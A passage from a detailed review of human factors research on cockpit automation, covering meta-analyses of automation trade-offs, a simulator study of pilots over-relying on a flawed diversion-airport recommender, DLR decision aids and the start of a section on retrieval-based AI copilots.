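The ranking becomes arbitrary when one design does more in an early phase and the other reaches a later one. Suppose aid C fetches and analyses everything thoroughly but proposes no airport, while aid D does a little of each and does propose one. If each phase scores 1 for low automation and 2 for high, C totals 4 and D totals 3, so C is more automated. If each phase instead counts double the one before it, C gets 6 and D gets 7, and the order reverses. The four-phase model gives no basis for choosing the weights. Onnasch and colleagues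 declined to rank such pairs, and none of their 18 experiments contained one. That was sound for a meta-analysis, but a designer choosing between a rich weather display and a simple recommender faces such a pair and can't use the degree of automation to compare them.

### The correlations, and what counts as a failure

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | One-sided p-value |
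|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | <0.001 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The evidence in the first row is strong, and the evidence in the other rows is much weaker. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and didn't change in four. The p-values are one-sided, so they count only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would roughly double them, and the p-value for situation awareness would then exceed the conventional threshold of 0.05.

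Onnasch and colleagues inferred a direct trade-off from this pattern. They argued that automation that improves routine performance and lowers workload also reduces situation awareness and the ability to take over, and that a given allocation of functions can favor only one of these two sets of outcomes. They also rejected the advice, common since the 1990s, that a medium degree of automation is best. In their reading, every increase in automation adds some risk, even at low degrees.

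Onnasch and colleagues' most influential claim is that the risk grows fastest when a machine goes from analysing information to also selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of machine, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people remember better what they have produced themselves, so someone who has been choosing actions knows the situation well enough to carry on alone. They advise that people keep some part in selecting and carrying out actions if taking over is a serious concern. Their explanation fits the results for the flight planners, who noticed more about the storm when they had to build a route leg by leg.

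However, the −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Juliane Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran both, and the correlations were −0.82 and −1. For breakdowns, the evidence for a sharp boundary between analysis and selection therefore comes only from these two experiments.

"Breakdown" here also means only that the machine stops and the person has to do the task by hand. An aid that stays on and gives wrong advice is a different failure, and probably a more worrying one in a diversion, because the crew may not know that anything has failed. The icing experiment, in which pilots did particularly badly with wrong commands, contributed only a +1 for routine performance. Onnasch and colleagues counted errors such as following wrong advice under situation awareness, reasoning that a person who follows it hasn't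 realised that the machine is mistaken. That inference is reasonable, but it makes the fourth row a mix of what people knew and what they did. A fall in that row can't explain why people follow bad advice, because following bad advice is part of the score.

### Kaber's critique and Wickens's reply

David Kaber, one of the two engineers whose defence of levels the National Academies committee adopted, also criticised the evidence for them. His article opened a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to the engineering news site EE World, it discussed the complaints that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. Kaber was also troubled that experiments produced conflicting results and that many used artificial tasks. He still wanted to keep the levels and describe them in finer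 detail, partly because designers had nothing better.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that the trade-off model could meet some of these concerns if researchers simplified it in some ways and elaborated it in others. NASA-hosted slides on the same model describe one possible elaboration, which is to make the automation transparent. Letting operators see what the automation is doing should protect their situation awareness and soften the effect of a failure without giving up the benefits, which the slides call a possible "free lunch". The 2014 meta-analysis found no effect of better displays, though with so few experiments it could easily have missed one.

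In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, their contribution to the special issue, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that finer detail would make levels of automation a useful idea. They study control rooms, and in twenty years of realistic simulator work they had seen little sign that models based on levels predict performance. They also cited practitioners who had tried levels and given up on them. An FAA working group reported in 2013 that several airlines had first defined levels of automation for the whole flight deck as a simple ranking. The airlines found that pilots switch the autopilot, flight director, automatic throttle and flight management computer on and off separately, in combinations that no ranking describes, so they changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling,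 nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful.

The airlines' experience is good evidence against describing a whole cockpit with a single level of automation. But the meta-analysis only compared two versions of one function, and the airlines' experience doesn't count much against that. Thomas Sheridan, who had helped to invent the levels in 1978, was more pessimistic than either side in his commentary. He expected the design of large systems to remain a matter "mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

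Jamieson and Skraaning also went back to the four experiments in the meta-analysis whose participants were not students. Professionals did something close to their own job in only two of them, the icing experiment and one with air traffic controllers. The controllers' results did not correlate with the degree of automation on any measure. The other two experiments used military personnel. One found that routine performance got worse with more automation, and the other found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the trade-off may hold for tasks that students can learn in a few hours but has little support in complex work. The difference between the student and non-student results is real, but the null results are weaker evidence than the comparison suggests, because one of the military experiments had six participants and the other had three in each condition.

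### The nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off on experts, using eight licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system manually and with three increasing degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. During each run a valve failed to close, and the crew had to find and manage the fault.

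Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. Workload and the crews' handling of the fault showed no effect. In their 2018 article, Jamieson and Skraaning reported a partial eta-squared of 0.30 for what appears to be the same experiment. This means that the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in situation awareness scores after allowing for the other factors in the analysis, which is a large effect by the usual conventions.

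Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections in the same issue of the journal *Human Factors*. Their most important objection is that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure, because the valve broke while the procedure system kept working. There is no obvious reason why a working aid for managing faults would make crews worse at managing them, and more of that aid might well make them better. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown any trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance during failures.

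The definition of failure seems to have been unclear from the start. The 2018 table lists the null result for performance under routine work, while the 2020 article treats the crews' performance as performance during a failure. Both labels are defensible because the plant had failed but the aid had not. An airline crew with a failed engine and a working diversion aid is in the same position, so the nuclear result is directly relevant to them and mildly reassuring. It doesn't apply to cases where the aid itself stops working or recommends the wrong airport.

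Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, a questionnaire asked operators which process parameters were important. An operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and taking over requires the second kind of knowledge. The answers may also reflect general knowledge of the plant. The objection seems strong. Operators questioned after a run have had time to work out what happened, whereas pausing the run to question them shows what they know at that moment.

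With only eight crews, a comparison between two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is larger than its standard deviation across crews, which is a large effect. The failure to find effects on workload and fault handling therefore proves little. But the same crews did show a significant rise in situation awareness. Low statistical power can't explain that result, so any objection to it has to be about the questionnaire.

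The fifth objection concerns the operators' own opinions. They reported more problems with being out of the loop as the degree of automation rose, a statistically reliable trend. Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted these ratings because performance didn't change. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight because the questions addressed the study's subject most directly. Experienced operators may well notice that they are losing track before their performance suffers, particularly if they can compensate by working harder. They may also be repeating what they learned about automation in training.

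*The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, addressed all five points without softening the sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues had taken a more modest position, writing that it remained an open question whether the effect carries over to complex work. The evidence from control rooms still seems to leave that question open. Both sides agree that there are too few experiments with professionals.

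Researchers also disagree about whether situation awareness scores predict performance at all. Joost de Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma argued in 2024 that human factors research relies on invalid constructs, citing work by Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues that found these scores correlate poorly with performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) rejects the charge as cherry-picking. On either view, a lower score on the freeze questions is a warning, but designers also need to measure what crews do after a failure.

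*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) pooled studies of cars that keep their distance automatically and of cars that largely drive themselves. With both, drivers had worse situation awareness than in manual driving if they took up another task, so the loss depends partly on where they direct the freed attention. The averages reported by Onnasch and colleagues don't show this condition. Findings on workload also remain mixed. In the background to their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe some studies that found suboptimal workload in partly automated driving and others that found about the same workload as in manual driving.

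### Ten helicopter pilots and a planning agent

An experiment from the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich came closer to cockpit conditions. In *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, Roth and Schulte (2022) tested ten male military helicopter pilots, who averaged 2,486 flight hours, in a research simulator. Each pilot also directed three reconnaissance drones while flying. Other units, such as ground convoys, asked to borrow a drone during the flight, and the pilot had to fit each request into his own mission plan.

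In the first of three conditions, the pilot planned without the agent's help. In the second, the agent offered a range of workable plans without rating them. In the third, it proposed the plan that scored best on criteria its designers had selected, and the pilot could accept or change it. Once the pilot confirmed a plan, the agent carried out the rescheduling. Each pilot flew six missions of 10 to 15 minutes, two per condition.

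Once per mission, the simulator froze without warning. The pilot then marked the three drones on an empty map and outlined the area around each mark where he expected the drone to be. Afterwards he rated the workload of handling requests on a scale from 0 to 6. The table gives changes relative to planning by hand, and lower is better in every column.

| Condition | Response time | Error in drone position | Size of the area drawn | Workload rating |
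|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | – | – | – | 2.05 |
| Agent offers alternatives | −29% | −3% | −21% | 2.30 |
| Agent proposes one plan | −34% | +25% | +30% | 1.80 |

With a single proposal, pilots answered faster and felt a lower workload, but they had a poorer sense of where their drones were. They seem to have been aware of this, since they drew larger areas and some said so. Roth and Schulte suggest that a pilot who works through a decision remembers the plan and the reasons for it, and can later reconstruct where each drone must be. Onnasch and colleagues explained their boundary in a similar way.

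The middle condition doesn't fit that boundary so neatly. An agent that generates options already automates part of selection, yet the pilots who chose among its alternatives located their drones about as well as those who planned by hand. Pilots did worse at this only when the agent picked the option. If that held up, the important boundary would fall within the selection phase, between listing options and choosing one, which is where FOR-DEC puts the weighing of risks and benefits. Generating alternatives did raise workload above the manual condition, because pilots had to switch between them and read each one on the map.

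These results are tentative. Roth and Schulte state that they are not statistically significant and offer them as trends, although they later call some of the differences significant. Response times in the manual condition varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.6 around a mean of 25.2, so a few slow answers may account for much of the gain. Pilots in that condition also had to reach for buttons that were far apart, while the agent's plans appeared in one compact dialog. Roth and Schulte measured performance by speed, not by the quality of the chosen plans. They never set the agent up to fail, so the experiment shows that pilots lost awareness but not whether that loss would have done any harm.

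### From pooled ranks to one cockpit

According to this research, adding a proposed airport to a display of weather and runway data will probably make routine decisions faster, but it will probably also leave the crew knowing somewhat less about the airports they didn't choose. That is enough reason for a designer to use the version without a proposal as the baseline in any trial, and to ask for evidence that the proposal is worth including. The National Academies committee drew a similar lesson for AI. It expected systems that help people understand events to be the most useful and the least likely to leave them out of the loop, and systems that take over an entire function to be the most likely to do so.

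The correlations don't measure the size of either effect. A tau of −0.34 is compatible with a crew that needs two more minutes and with a crew that loses the aircraft. The correlations therefore can't be used to estimate the gain and loss in the break-even calculation for the icing displays. The studies with professionals are also too few and too small to show that experience protects airline pilots, and the pilots in the icing research were professionals.

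So the designer has to run the comparison in the cockpit in question, with more than one kind of simulated failure. In one scenario, the aircraft should fail while the aid works, as in the nuclear experiment. In another, the aid should stop working halfway through a diversion, as in the experiments behind the −0.34. In a third, which a design could fail even after passing the first two, the aid should stay on but recommend the wrong airport. Some crews should face this third scenario first, before other simulated faults have taught them to expect one.

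## Choosing a diversion airport: thirty-two pilots and four versions of an assistant

Zhang and colleagues tested how pilots respond when a diversion aid keeps working but recommends the wrong airport. The 32 participants were professional pilots from four German airlines. Thirty were first officers and two were captains, and their median experience was 2,500 flight hours. Each sat alone at a simulated Airbus A320, and a tablet beside it listed the surrounding airports.

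The thirty-two pilots each used one of four versions of the tablet, with eight pilots per version. All four versions showed a map and the same table of airports, which listed runway data, weather, operational information, flying time and remaining fuel.

| Version | In normal flight | After the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | The plain table |
| Recommendations | Nothing | The table sorted by a score, with up to three airports recommended and problem values in yellow or red |
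| Continuous support | The table, with problem values in yellow or red | The same table, with the colours adjusted to the type of emergency |
| Combined | As continuous support | As recommendations |

The recommendations version provides recommendation-centric support, meaning that its main output is a proposed final decision. Continuous support highlights relevant facts throughout the flight but proposes no decision. For example, it might leave a 16-knot crosswind unmarked in cruise but highlight it after an engine fails.

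Even the baseline was better than what pilots have now. Thirty of the 32 said that the tablet's greatest value was its quick overview of information they otherwise collect from several places. No group worked with today's tools, so the experiment can't show how much any version would improve on a present-day cockpit. The baseline pilots also saw no table until the emergency. If pilots with continuous support did better or worse than them, the cause could be the colours or the extra time with the table. Another group with a plain table throughout the flight would have separated these two effects.

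### A score tuned by hand

The recommendations came from a scoring function. For each airport *a*, it adds up a subscore *s* for every criterion, multiplied by a weight *w*:

$$S(a) = \sum_i w_i \, s_i(a)$$

Each subscore is made of straight-line pieces. It rises gently when an airport exceeds a criterion and drops steeply when the airport falls short.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the criteria are 30 minutes of fuel on arrival and 300 metres of runway to spare, weighted equally. An airport gains 1 point for every 10 minutes or 100 metres above a criterion and loses 3 points for the same amount below it. Airport P leaves 70 minutes of fuel but only 200 metres of runway, so it scores 4 − 3 = 1. Airport Q leaves 40 minutes and 400 metres, so it scores 1 + 1 = 2 and ranks first. If the penalty were only 1 point, P would rank first, 3 to 2. P would also rank first, 4 to 3, if the pilot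 relaxed the runway criterion to 200 metres. Pilots could edit the criteria in this way, and the ranking changed to match.

Zhang and colleagues tuned the function by hand rather than learning it from data. They argue that it uses so many criteria that a pilot would find its choice of top airport as hard to understand as a deep neural network's. That makes it a fair stand-in for a learned agent's opacity but a weaker one for its errors. The researchers knew exactly what the function left out, whereas even the developers of a learned model may not know its gaps. Other researchers are trying to learn the ranking while keeping it readable. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* compares a neural network with learning classifier systems, which learn sets of if-then rules, and finds that one of the rule-based models best balances accuracy and transparency.

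### An engine, a heart attack and a power cut

All the pilots flew the same three scenarios in the same order. The researchers had first asked a focus group of four other pilots how they would decide in each.

The engine failed during the climb on a flight from Geneva to London. The score favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, a large, well-equipped airport, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. The researchers put this case first to build trust in the tablet, since a real system would usually be right.

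In the medical emergency, a passenger had a heart attack over the open sea between Tenerife and the European mainland. The score favoured Casablanca, the nearest airport. The researchers expected resistance because the focus group had wanted to stay in Europe and fly to Faro or back to Tenerife, but 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Every pilot who saw the recommendation followed it. This doesn't show that they deferred to the assistant, because seven of the eight baseline pilots also chose Casablanca without seeing a recommendation.

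The last flight was from Sharm El Sheikh to Hamburg. About an hour before landing, the pilot received a message that a power outage had closed Hamburg for at least the next few hours. The score, which had no term for traffic, ranked Hanover first. Hanover is the usual alternate for Hamburg and has good ground connections for the passengers, but every other aircraft bound for Hamburg would also need somewhere to land. In the real incident that inspired the scenario, so many diverted to Hanover that it filled up.

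The focus group brought up the traffic without prompting and preferred airports along the route, such as Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig. The researchers gave those airports slightly worse but workable weather to make Hanover look better at first glance. Pilots who asked were told that their company preferred Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf.

The researchers had told all the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table, and encouraged them to consider whatever they would on a real flight. If a pilot asked about traffic at Hanover, or mentioned it but expected to be able to land, the researchers replied that the airport was already running out of capacity. A pilot who ended up choosing Hanover had therefore never mentioned traffic, and Zhang and colleagues counted that choice as overreliance.

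| Version (eight pilots each) | Chose Hanover | Chose Berlin | Chose another airport | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Continuous support | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Combined | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

### What eight pilots per version can show

Seven of the sixteen pilots in the baseline and recommendations groups chose Hanover. Fisher's exact test takes that total as given and asks how often chance alone would put at least six of the seven in the recommendations group:

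$$p = \frac{\binom{8}{6}\binom{8}{1} + \binom{8}{7}\binom{8}{0}}{\binom{16}{7}} = \frac{224 + 8}{11440} \approx 0.02$$

The p-value of 0.02 comes from a one-sided test, which Zhang and colleagues used because they expected AI to increase overreliance. A two-sided test gives 0.04. They also compared the other two aids with the baseline (p = 0.14 for continuous support and 0.28 for the combined version). The simplest correction for three comparisons raises the 0.02 to 0.06. If one fewer pilot with recommendations had chosen Hanover, the uncorrected one-sided value would also have been 0.06.

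Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely as baseline pilots to choose Hanover, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39.18, which includes 1, or no difference. This doesn't contradict the test, because the interval is two-sided and relies on an approximation that works poorly when one group has a single case. Still, the interval is so wide that the experiment estimates the size of the effect very imprecisely. The direction of the effect agrees with the 1994 flight-planning experiment.

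The evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations is much weaker. Six of eight against four of eight gives

$$p = \frac{\binom{8}{6}\binom{8}{4} + \binom{8}{7}\binom{8}{3} + \binom{8}{8}\binom{8}{2}}{\binom{16}{10}} = \frac{2436}{8008} \approx 0.30$$

which is no real evidence of a difference. Six against three, the comparison with the combined version, gives about 0.16. Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous support allows designers to show recommendations "with less overreliance", which goes further than these counts do.

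The last column of the table also complicates the result for the baseline. Two baseline pilots chose Berlin because it was closer and never discussed Hanover in depth, so they avoided the traffic problem without noticing it. Five baseline pilots rejected Hanover because of the traffic, compared with two who had recommendations (one-sided p ≈ 0.16). Only the destination matters to the passengers, but the number of pilots who thought of traffic is a better measure of whether a recommendation stops pilots from thinking beyond the table, and it supports that claim less firmly.

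In the recommendations group, all five pilots who considered the recommended airports went to Hanover. Three others ignored the recommendations, and two of those three thought of the traffic. Ignoring the advice may have left them free to think, or pilots who usually think for themselves may be more likely both to ignore advice and to remember traffic.

### Forward and backward reasoning

Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to the direction in which pilots reason. In forward reasoning, the pilot starts from the facts and works towards a choice, as FOR-DEC prescribes. In backward reasoning, the pilot starts from a proposed answer and looks for flaws in it.

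The Hanover scenario shows why the direction could matter. A pilot can start from Hanover, check it against the table and find an acceptable runway, workable weather and enough fuel, but the table doesn't show the traffic. One who starts from "Hamburg has closed" is more likely to wonder where the other flights will go.

The pilots thought aloud, and their comments partly fit this account. After the engine failure, all eight pilots with recommendations started from the recommended airports, while six of the eight with continuous support came up with their own options. In the medical emergency, five pilots with continuous support and three with the combined version used a plan they had made during normal flight, such as which airport to use in a very urgent situation. Six pilots with the combined version treated the recommendation as confirmation of what they already had in mind.

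The labels are partly a matter of interpretation, though. In the medical emergency, four pilots with recommendations only checked whether the first airport in the table would work, which the researchers took as a sign of backward reasoning. Three pilots with continuous support did the same, even though the first airport in their table was only the nearest one. Pilots short of time often check the first plausible option, whatever the screen shows.

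Prepared plans were also fragile. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine, and the aircraft moved so far in that time that they had to reorient themselves before choosing an airport. In the Hanover scenario, most had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but then needed a convenient airport near Hamburg and had no reason to hurry. Continuous support helped most in the medical emergency, which resembled what pilots had imagined and involved no interruptions.

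The 1994 experiment left open whether experts who study a problem first are better protected from a bad suggestion. Here, the recommendations and combined groups received the same advice at the same moment, but only the combined group had worked with the table beforehand. Three pilots in the combined group chose Hanover, compared with six in the recommendations group, a difference in the predicted direction. But the plans the combined group had made didn't apply to this scenario, so the plans probably don't explain the difference. Familiarity with the table or chance might explain it.

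### When a colour works as advice

Half the pilots with continuous support chose Hanover, although their tablet recommended nothing. The tablet's colours seem to be part of the reason. Berlin and some other airports had slightly wet runways, with braking reported as "medium to good", and the tablet marked this in red. Baseline pilots, who saw the same words without the colour, either remarked briefly that the braking was not critical or said nothing about it. Many pilots who saw the red also considered the braking not critical but still found the colour hard to ignore. One of them, who had continuous support, said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good", and began looking at Hanover.

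Three pilots in that group looked for airports with no highlighted values. Used this way, the highlights act much like a ranking, because they remove options before the pilot has weighed them. Highlighting counts as analysis in the four-phase model, and the pooled experiments suggest that automating analysis is relatively safe. But a badly chosen threshold can still let the machine influence selection. The pilots themselves judged this threshold to be wrong, since a slightly wet runway is no reason to avoid Berlin. Designers could look for such errors by asking pilots whether each value that turns red would make them change their plan.

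### Decision times

Zhang and colleagues measured how long each pilot took to announce an airport after opening the table or switching it to emergency mode.

| Scenario | Difference | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Recommendations 85 seconds faster than baseline | −4 to 174 | 0.066 |
| Engine failure | Continuous support 99 seconds faster than baseline | 10 to 188 | 0.025 |
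| Engine failure | Combined 119 seconds faster than baseline | 30 to 208 | 0.006 |
| Medical emergency | Combined 82 seconds faster than recommendations | −6 to 170 | 0.073 |
| Airport closure | No reliable difference between the four versions | – | 0.66 |

The researchers treat any p-value below 0.1 as significant. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, recommendations alone didn't significantly improve on the baseline in any scenario, and the combined version didn't significantly improve on recommendations. In the medical emergency, baseline pilots were about as fast as those with recommendations or continuous support, because checking the nearest airport takes little time with any table. After the airport closure, pilots had no reason to decide quickly.

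Surprisingly, pilots were no faster with recommendations than with continuous support, and tended to be slower in the first two scenarios. The researchers attribute this to pilots still having to check the recommended airport, which uses up the time saved. A pilot in the baseline group predicted this, saying that with a recommendation to question "you'll probably need ages to figure it all out".

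The measurement excludes the time pilots spent with the table before the emergency. Moving work into cruise usually helps, since pilots have time to spare then. But these pilots knew they were in an experiment about diversions, and each scenario began only a couple of minutes before the incident. On an ordinary flight, after hundreds of uneventful ones, they would probably study the surrounding airports less closely and so save less time in an emergency.

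### Seventeen for recommendations, eleven against

In interviews after the flights, 17 pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Those in favour said a ranking helped them focus on good options quickly, and some thought questioning the system was part of their job. Those against felt that recommendations took the decision away from them. One pilot who had used the combined version described the temptation as "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". All the pilots accepted the highlights, which they found less patronising, although seven insisted they had to make sense. Acceptance is a poor guide to safety here, because the highlights seem to have biased pilots too.

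Several pilots suggested that the assistant show its recommendation only after the pilot has reached a decision. One compared this to a captain who doesn't name a preferred airport until the first officer has spoken, because the first officer would probably just agree. This would preserve the value of a second opinion, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it. Earlier studies outside aviation found that such forced delays reduce overreliance, but that people dislike them.

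Much research on explainable AI tries to show users how a model works. Only three of these pilots asked why the system had recommended a particular airport, while 17 wanted to know what its figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve. Good answers would help, but they wouldn't have been enough at Hanover. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations overlooked the traffic there, although everyone had heard beforehand that the AI considered only what was in the table. One pilot proposed adding an empty column for factors that the system doesn't cover. That might work better than a general warning, because a blank cell next to each airport would remind pilots to consider those factors.

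Editing the criteria also carries a risk. Some pilots whose preferred airport wasn't recommended relaxed criteria until it was, then took the result as confirmation. Sometimes the original criterion was too strict, but a recommendation is no longer independent evidence once a pilot has adjusted the criteria to get it. The system worked as a second opinion should for one pilot, who couldn't get it to recommend their preferred airport and so reconsidered the decision.

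The experiment has limits beyond its size. Airliners have two pilots, and a second pilot might have mentioned the traffic. Almost all the participants were first officers, but the captain has the final authority. The pilots announced a destination without flying there, so they never had to notice later that a choice had gone wrong. Everyone saw the flawed recommendation last, after the tablet had proposed two sensible airports. This order resembles long use of a reliable system, but the experiment can't show how pilots would treat a system they had just started using.

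### What pilots had asked for beforehand

The same group had developed the two kinds of support through interviews. Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, showed three pilots two mock-ups: one that ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set, and one that marked possible problems throughout the flight without ranking anything. Pilots seemed to prefer the second, though this finding was preliminary.

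That preference did not hold in a larger sample. *Resilience Through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath and colleagues, 2023) reported on eight pilots, apparently including the original three. Five preferred the ranking, mostly because it looked less cluttered and made good options easier to see, and two preferred the hints. Five said they would like both. Five praised being able to plan ahead in normal flight, which only the hints were designed to support, so most of them seem to have missed the main difference. The pilots watched a demonstration over a video call and never used either mock-up.

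Seven of the eight pilots said they would use such a system only if they could rely on it. One said that if he had to wonder whether it had missed something, "it occupies me more than making the decision myself". Yet six said they would double-check its output, and five said they would first decide for themselves. In the later experiment, most pilots who received recommendations did neither well enough to catch the traffic problem. These were different pilots, so the result doesn't prove that the first eight were wrong about themselves, but it is a reason to give more weight to tests with wrong advice than to what pilots expect they would do.

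The Hanover scenario appears to come from one of these interviews. A pilot bound for Hamburg had landed at an airport on the way because he feared that the diverted traffic would leave him circling near Hanover, with too little fuel to go anywhere else. The hints mock-up had a row for average waiting time and a warning about heavy traffic at Frankfurt. The designers therefore knew about this factor and left it out of the later score to see whether pilots would supply it, whereas in service the missing factor would be one that nobody had thought of.

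Storath and colleagues also recorded a legal motive for following advice, regardless of the advice's quality. One pilot said that after an accident, he could show a judge a screenshot of a certified system's recommendation. A pilot who wrongly overruled the recommendation would have no such defence. None of the simulator experiments reproduces this pressure.

### DLR's diversion interface and IPAS

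DLR, whose psychologists helped to create FOR-DEC, has built its own aids for the same decision, partly for future airliners flown by one pilot. *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* (Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, 2025) tested an interface that ranks airports by distance, fuel on arrival, spare runway, crosswind and forecast thunderstorms. A survey of pilots had confirmed that the first four matter when they choose where to divert. *DLR project NICo* (Schmitz and Buch, 2026) describes what appears to be the same survey, with eleven participants.

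The ranking method, TOPSIS, constructs an imaginary best airport, with the best value found on every factor, and an imaginary worst one. A real airport's score is its closeness to the best:

$$C = \frac{d_{\text{worst}}}{d_{\text{best}} + d_{\text{worst}}}$$

where the two *d*'s are its distances from the worst and best airports. An airport that matched the best on everything would score 1. All five factors count equally, which is simple to explain but doesn't suit every failure. One test scenario was a jammed rudder, which lowers the permitted crosswind on landing to 15 knots and makes crosswind the decisive factor. With equal weights, a short distance and plenty of fuel can compensate for a crosswind that rules the airport out. The pilot has to catch this with the interface's filters or from its red runway markings.

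Fourteen pilots worked through the jammed rudder and a hydraulic failure by video conference, without operating the software themselves. Most rated the interface favourably, and eleven approved of its support in the hydraulic case. They were less happy with a view that compared airports using bars scaled to the largest value, and thirteen said that the filter for company airports didn't cover what an airline needs. The study had no control group and didn't include a deliberately wrong ranking. It also left out urgent failures, because the researchers expected pilots in a hurry to take the nearest suitable airport and make little use of the tool.

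Gonzalez Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *DLR Project NICo*, tested the assistant with seven two-pilot crews in a full-motion A320 simulator, a setup closer to airline practice. The crews faced a malfunction in bad weather but had time to decide. According to a preliminary analysis, the crews valued a ranking they could understand.

DLR's other aid, the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), covers more of the decision. After a technical fault, the emergency version shows how the fault affects the flight and what an airport must therefore offer, then lists airports with an overall rating for each. Coloured icons summarise each airport's distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and operations, and another page gives the individual values. In *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit*, Djartov and Würfel (2025) report that pilots appreciated how IPAS analysed options, gathered information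 and provided structure.

*User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) extended IPAS to normal flight, for reasons similar to those for continuous support. Emergencies are so rare that pilots who used the system only during them would have little basis for judging when to trust it. The new version showed expected problems, such as a strong crosswind or a closed runway at the destination, on a timeline of the flight and listed nearby alternate airports. Eighteen pilots tried it in a cockpit simulator and gave it an average score of 75.49 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where scores above 68 count as better than average.

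Half of them also had pages that explained the messages and airport ratings. These pilots didn't trust the system significantly more than the others on any of the overall trust scales. The two groups differed on only one question, whether they had enough information to trust the system adequately, and only in the second session. With nine pilots per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The system's output was simulated. Ternus wrote the messages with help from two pilots and an engineer, so the ratings concern the interface and not an AI's judgement.

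DLR has since ended LOKI, a four-year project on cooperation between people and AI that included IPAS. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, pilots wanted to know why the system recommended something and what its limitations were before they relied on it. The article gives no sample size or scores. None of these DLR studies gave pilots a wrong recommendation and counted how many followed it, so a system could score well on usability and still produce a result like the one at Hanover.

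DLR is also developing Hawkeye, a system that compares up to 15 factors per airport and always displays the three best airports. The combined version tested on the 32 pilots held back its recommendations until an emergency so that pilots could first form their own view. Seeing Hawkeye's recommendations from the start of the flight would give pilots more time to find fault with them, but pilots may then base their own plan B on what the system suggests.

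## Assistants that retrieve, check and propose: the Stanford–Air Force trial, AIR-DA and Merlin Pilot

The diversion aids all address one large, rare decision. Three newer assistants help with smaller, more frequent decisions, such as which checklist to open or which heading to fly. All three must interpret human language, but they differ in how much of the decision they take on.

| Phase | Stanford assistant | AIR-DA | Merlin Pilot |
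|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Searches manuals and checklists | Follows the radio exchange with air traffic control | Listens to the controller and reads the aircraft's sensors |
| Analysis | Turns the passages into guidance | Supports situation awareness | Interprets the instruction |
| Selection | May suggest what to do | Supports decisions in cruise | Proposes the next action |
| Implementation | None | None described | Flies the aircraft once the pilot consents |

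### From a warning light to a paragraph of guidance

*Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) describes an iPad assistant that searches manuals and checklists when something goes wrong in flight. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages in a set of documents and a language model (software trained on large amounts of text) writes an answer from them. Without it, a pilot who sees a warning light has to search the same documents by hand.

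The same laboratory has published the design of a simulator assistant, which may differ from the one that flew. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes connecting it to a simulated Airbus A320neo. Beforehand, the software cuts the manuals into short overlapping chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the pilot asks a question or a master warning goes off, the software collects the flight data and the aircraft's fault messages, converts the query into numbers in the same way, and picks the ten closest chunks. It sends these to the language model, GPT-4o, along with the runways and weather at nearby airports. The model writes brief advice, and the pilot can ask follow-up questions.

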